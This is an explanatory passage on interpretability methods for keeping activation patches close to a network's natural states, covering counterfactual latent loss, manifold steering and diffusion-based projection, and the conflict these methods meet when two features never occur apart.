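When a few red circles occur naturally, the simplest remedy is to use them. The researcher finds them using labels from people or from the program that drew the pictures. A probe is a poor substitute for these labels, because a probe trained on correlated data may itself confuse colour with shape. She then pairs each red circle with a blue circle of the same size on the same background, and copies a component's activity from the run on the red circle into the run on the blue one. The patched run combines "red" with "circle", as the network's own run on the red circle does.

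Copying a component's whole activity instead of a single direction helps because it puts the component in a state that it also reaches without intervention. In the unmodified models that Liu and Chen tested, none of the successful swaps of whole activations relied on later neurons leaving their usual ranges. The component's state may still be inconsistent with the rest of the network, which is processing a blue circle, but close matching keeps this inconsistency small.

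Close matching uses up rare cases quickly. Three sizes and four backgrounds make twelve settings to match, so if the data contain only ten red circles, at least two settings will have none. Rare cases may also be unusual in other ways. X-rays with a hospital's stamp but no lung shadow might all come from one ward with a different machine, and the researcher would mistake the machine's effect for the stamp's.

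Someone who controls the source of the inputs can produce the missing cases instead. In an experiment on a language model, Grant and colleagues generated a suitable text for every intervention because their dataset contained few natural states with the required pairs of values.

### Measuring how far a patch strays

Without matched cases, a researcher can at least check whether her patched states look ordinary. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) did this for the language model Gemma 3 by comparing altered states with the natural variation across 3,000 trials. The altered states had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals, where 1 means that two states point in the same direction. But about 95% of pairs of natural states had a similarity of at least 0.997, so a similarity above 0.99 doesn't quite show that every altered state was ordinary.

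The study's control is more convincing. The same interventions one word position later moved the states about as far but had a markedly different effect on the model's expressed confidence, so general disruption is unlikely to explain the result. A hidden pathway that only the first position activates could still explain it. Liu and Chen showed, by planting pathways, that such effects can come from states close to natural ones.

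*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, automates this kind of check. It flags a patched state if its distance from the average natural state exceeds 2, after adjusting for how much natural states vary in each direction. It then labels the divergence pernicious if the patch has at least a tenth of the original effect, and harmless otherwise.

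Both steps have problems. The distance formula, applied as written to a layer of 500 units, gives typical natural states a distance of about √500, or 22, so the software would flag nearly all of them. A large effect from an unnatural state may be the network's real response to an unfamiliar combination, so it isn't necessarily misleading. The library's documentation also cites Grant and colleagues as showing that a non-trivial share of large patch effects is spurious, but they constructed examples of spurious effects and did not measure how common such effects are.

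### The counterfactual latent loss

Grant and colleagues propose changing the intervention so that it lands closer to natural states. They start from distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns how to divide a layer's activity into parts that carry different variables. Their addition, the counterfactual latent loss, works as follows for a patch that should turn a blue circle into a red one:

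1. Write down the values that both variables should have after the patch, here "red" and "circle".
2. Collect natural states that have both values, and average them. This average is the counterfactual latent vector.
3. Carry out the patch and compare the result with the average.
4. Adjust the division into parts to reduce the difference, without changing the network.

If h is the patched state and t is the average, the loss is

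½ × (distance between h and t)² - ½ × (cosine similarity of h and t).

The first term penalises distance, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, Grant and colleagues added this loss to the usual one, which rewards the patch for producing the intended answer. When the new loss had a small weight, the patched states moved closer to natural ones and the patches succeeded as often as before.

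They also tested a version of the loss that compares only the parts carrying each variable and ignores the answer. They made artificial activations with two features, one taking two values and the other five, and trained a small network to tell the ten combinations apart. The earth mover's distance between patched and natural states was 0.032 with the usual loss and 0.007 with the new one, a drop of more than three-quarters. Accuracy, meaning how often the patched network gave the intended answer, was already 0.997 with the usual loss and was 0.999 with the new one.

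It matters more whether less divergence helps a patch work on data it wasn't trained on. Grant and colleagues trained on one group of four combinations and tested on another group with different spacing. The new loss did better, and across 30 training runs, divergence explained 73% of the variance in accuracy on the new group. The slope was -0.34, so reducing divergence from 0.032 to 0.007 would predict a gain of less than one percentage point. The runs also used three different mixtures of losses, so something other than divergence may have contributed to the correlation.

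Grant and colleagues warn that reducing divergence lowers the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't rule them out. An average of natural states also may not behave like a natural state. In their small network with three ReLU units, the two natural states of class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and their average is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). All three units output zero for this average, so the network doesn't assign it to class A, and a patch with this average as its target would fail even if it hit the target exactly.

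Liu and Chen tried a related penalty that applies to the later layers instead of the patched one. It grows as activity in those layers moves away from what natural inputs with the intended answer produce. They tested it on the pronoun task in GPT-2 small with the three easier families of planted pathway. Without the penalty, DAS succeeded in 94% to 98% of cases, and nearly all of the successes relied mainly on the planted pathways. With the penalty, it succeeded in 87% to 89% of cases, and fewer than 5% of the successes relied on those pathways, because the search had found the model's own mechanism instead.

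The penalty did not help much when Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the genuine signal. The search succeeded less often, but at least 92% of its remaining successes still relied mainly on the planted pathways. They tested the penalty only on GPT-2.

### Manifold steering

Mean-difference patching moves an activation in a straight line, which is a poor choice if natural states lie on a curve. For example, if the states for the seven days of the week form a ring, a straight line between days on opposite sides passes near the centre, where no natural states lie.

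In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) moved along the curve instead. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" and averaged the activations for each correct answer. They fitted a smooth curve through these averages, and a second curve through the model's average output probabilities. To steer from one day to another, they replaced the activation with each of 50 successive points along the first curve, or along a straight line for comparison.

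The model's preferred answer passed through the days in order along the curve, but it jumped between non-adjacent days along the straight line, where unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day. The table shows the average distance between the steered outputs and the curve of natural outputs, so lower numbers mean more natural outputs.

| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
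|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Wurgaft and colleagues also worked backwards, searching for activations that would make the outputs follow the natural curve. The paths they found resembled the curve of natural activations more than a straight line did, though the match was weaker for ages than for the other tasks. In these tasks, natural outputs and natural internal states tend to go together, but an unusual pathway can still produce an output that looks natural.

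The most relevant experiment for combinations of features uses a grid of 25 words. The prompt is a random walk over the grid, and the model learns from it which words are neighbours. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a surface through the average activations for the 25 positions. Moving along one coordinate of the surface changed the row and left the column almost unchanged, and moving along the other did the reverse. So a researcher can sometimes change one feature at a time without leaving the natural region.

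However, the grid contains every combination of row and column, and the surface passes through an average for each. The method also requires the researcher to know how the values are arranged. This was easy in the other tasks because days, months, letters and ages have a familiar order. Wurgaft and colleagues leave open whether the method extends to more abstract concepts, such as a model's tendency to flatter its users. Even for weekdays, the curve is partly a guess, because the seven averages determine only seven points and the fitting procedure estimates the rest.

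### Projection onto a learned model of natural states

A researcher who doesn't know the shape of the natural region can train a second network to learn it. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models on one billion activations from a middle layer of Llama models. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic examples by removing the noise in small steps.

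The method corrects an altered activation by mixing it with an equal share of noise and using the diffusion model to remove the noise in 20 steps. The noise hides details of the altered activation, and the diffusion model replaces them with details typical of natural activations. More noise gives a stronger correction but preserves less of the researcher's change.

Luo and colleagues tested the correction on 500 features from a sparse autoencoder. Strong steering along such features can make a language model repeat itself. The correction made the text more fluent at the same strength of the intended concept. Replacing ordinary activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions raised the language model's prediction error by 0.198, compared with 0.051 for reconstructions from the diffusion model used for the correction.

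The longest training run took a manageable 5.6 days on one processor, but in most of the experiments each diffusion model covers only one layer. The model also treats each word position separately, so it can't detect when two positions hold activity that never occurs together. And it has no access to the original activation, so the correction may lose information the researcher wanted to keep.

Better fluency is a good reason to use the method for controlling a model, but projection has a further problem when the aim is to find out how the model works. An effect that disappears after projection may still have come from an ordinary mechanism, as Grant and colleagues' small network shows. They project the patched class B states onto the line between the two natural class A states. In case 1, where the patch worked only through the silent unit, the effect disappears, and they take this as confirmation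 that it came from divergence. But the state from case 2 projects to the same point, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), so its effect disappears too, even though that patch worked through a unit that the network uses for a natural A state.

### The conflict between naturalness and separation

All these methods need natural examples of the combination the researcher wants to create. If red and square always occur together, there are no natural examples of one without the other. The argument that follows is an inference from how the methods work, not an experimental result.

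Let (0, 0) be the state for a blue circle and (1, 1) the state for a red square, and suppose that these are the only natural states. The counterfactual latent loss has no red circles to average, so it has no target. A curve fitted to the natural states runs from one to the other, so moving along it changes colour and shape together. Projection does produce an answer, but it has to send (1, 0) and (0, 1) to one of the two natural states. The researcher then believes that she is measuring f10 and f01, although each output is really f11 or f00. If f11 is 1 and f00 is 0, she gets one of these results:

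| "Red only" lands on | "Square only" lands on | Measured contrast | Apparent rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue circle | Blue circle | +1 | AND |
| Red square | Red square | -1 | OR |
| Red square | Blue circle | 0 | Red alone |
| Blue circle | Red square | 0 | Square alone |

The apparent rule depends entirely on the projection, and would be the same for any network that gives these outputs on the training pictures. An ideal diffusion model would do no better. If the two natural states are equally common, both mixed states are equally far from them, so the random noise decides where each one ends up. Averaged over many runs, each mixed case scores (f11 + f00)/2, and the contrast is

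f11 - (f11 + f00) + f00 = 0.

This is zero even for a perfect AND gate, and a researcher could mistake it for evidence that the network doesn't combine the features.

More generally, if two networks give the same outputs for every natural state, they will both pass or both fail any strictly natural test. A strictly natural test therefore can't separate two features that never occur apart.

The conflict is this sharp only if "natural" means "produced by the inputs the network receives in training or use". A drawn red circle doesn't meet that standard, but a researcher who accepts such pictures can average the internal states they produce, fit a surface through those states or train a diffusion model on them. These methods keep her patches close to how the network processes red circles, but they can't determine whether red circles should count.

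### Learning each feature where it does vary

Sometimes the features vary separately in combinations other than those of interest. Suppose the training pictures also include red and blue triangles, and green circles and squares. The researcher can measure how the activations change with colour among the triangles and with shape among the green pictures. Adding the change from blue to red to the activations for a blue circle then gives an estimate of the activations for a red circle.

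The estimated state is still one that no training picture produces, but the researcher now has evidence about which part of it stands for red. Blue circles and red squares alone could not give her that evidence. She has to assume that the network represents colour in the same way for circles and triangles. She can partly test this assumption on pictures that do occur. If it holds, adding the colour change (blue to red) and the shape change (circle to square) to the state for a blue circle should match the real state for a red square.

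In their experiment with ten combinations, Grant and colleagues withheld two combinations from each search and tested the result on data that included them. The patches remained almost perfectly accurate. This shows that a division into features can carry over to combinations not used in the search. However, the network had been trained on all ten, so its states for the withheld combinations were already well organised. A network never trained on red circles may process them less predictably.

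Another option is to measure the interaction contrast for a related pair, such as red and triangle, if all four cases occur. This test would use entirely natural inputs, but it would give only indirect evidence about red and square, because a network may combine colour with different shapes in different ways.

### Reading the mechanism from the weights

In a small network, the researcher may not need an intervention at all. Consider again the classifier that computes

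red + square - ReLU(red - square).

A researcher can tell from the weights alone that the network adds the two features on its training pictures, and that a unit that is silent on those pictures would change the network's response to something red but not square.

This doesn't remove the conflict, since the second half of her report is still about a state that never occurs. But she does learn which unit would produce the response and whether the network ever uses that unit on natural inputs. A patching experiment that measures only the final score can't show her either of these.

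She also has to know which internal activity stands for red. If natural inputs only ever put the layer at (0, 0) or (1, 1), its two units always change together, and their activity doesn't show which one represents colour and which represents shape. She has to trace the weights back to the input, where colour and shape affect the pixels differently. That is feasible for a classifier of simple drawings, but much harder for a language model, which has thousands of units in many layers between the words and the activity she wants to interpret.
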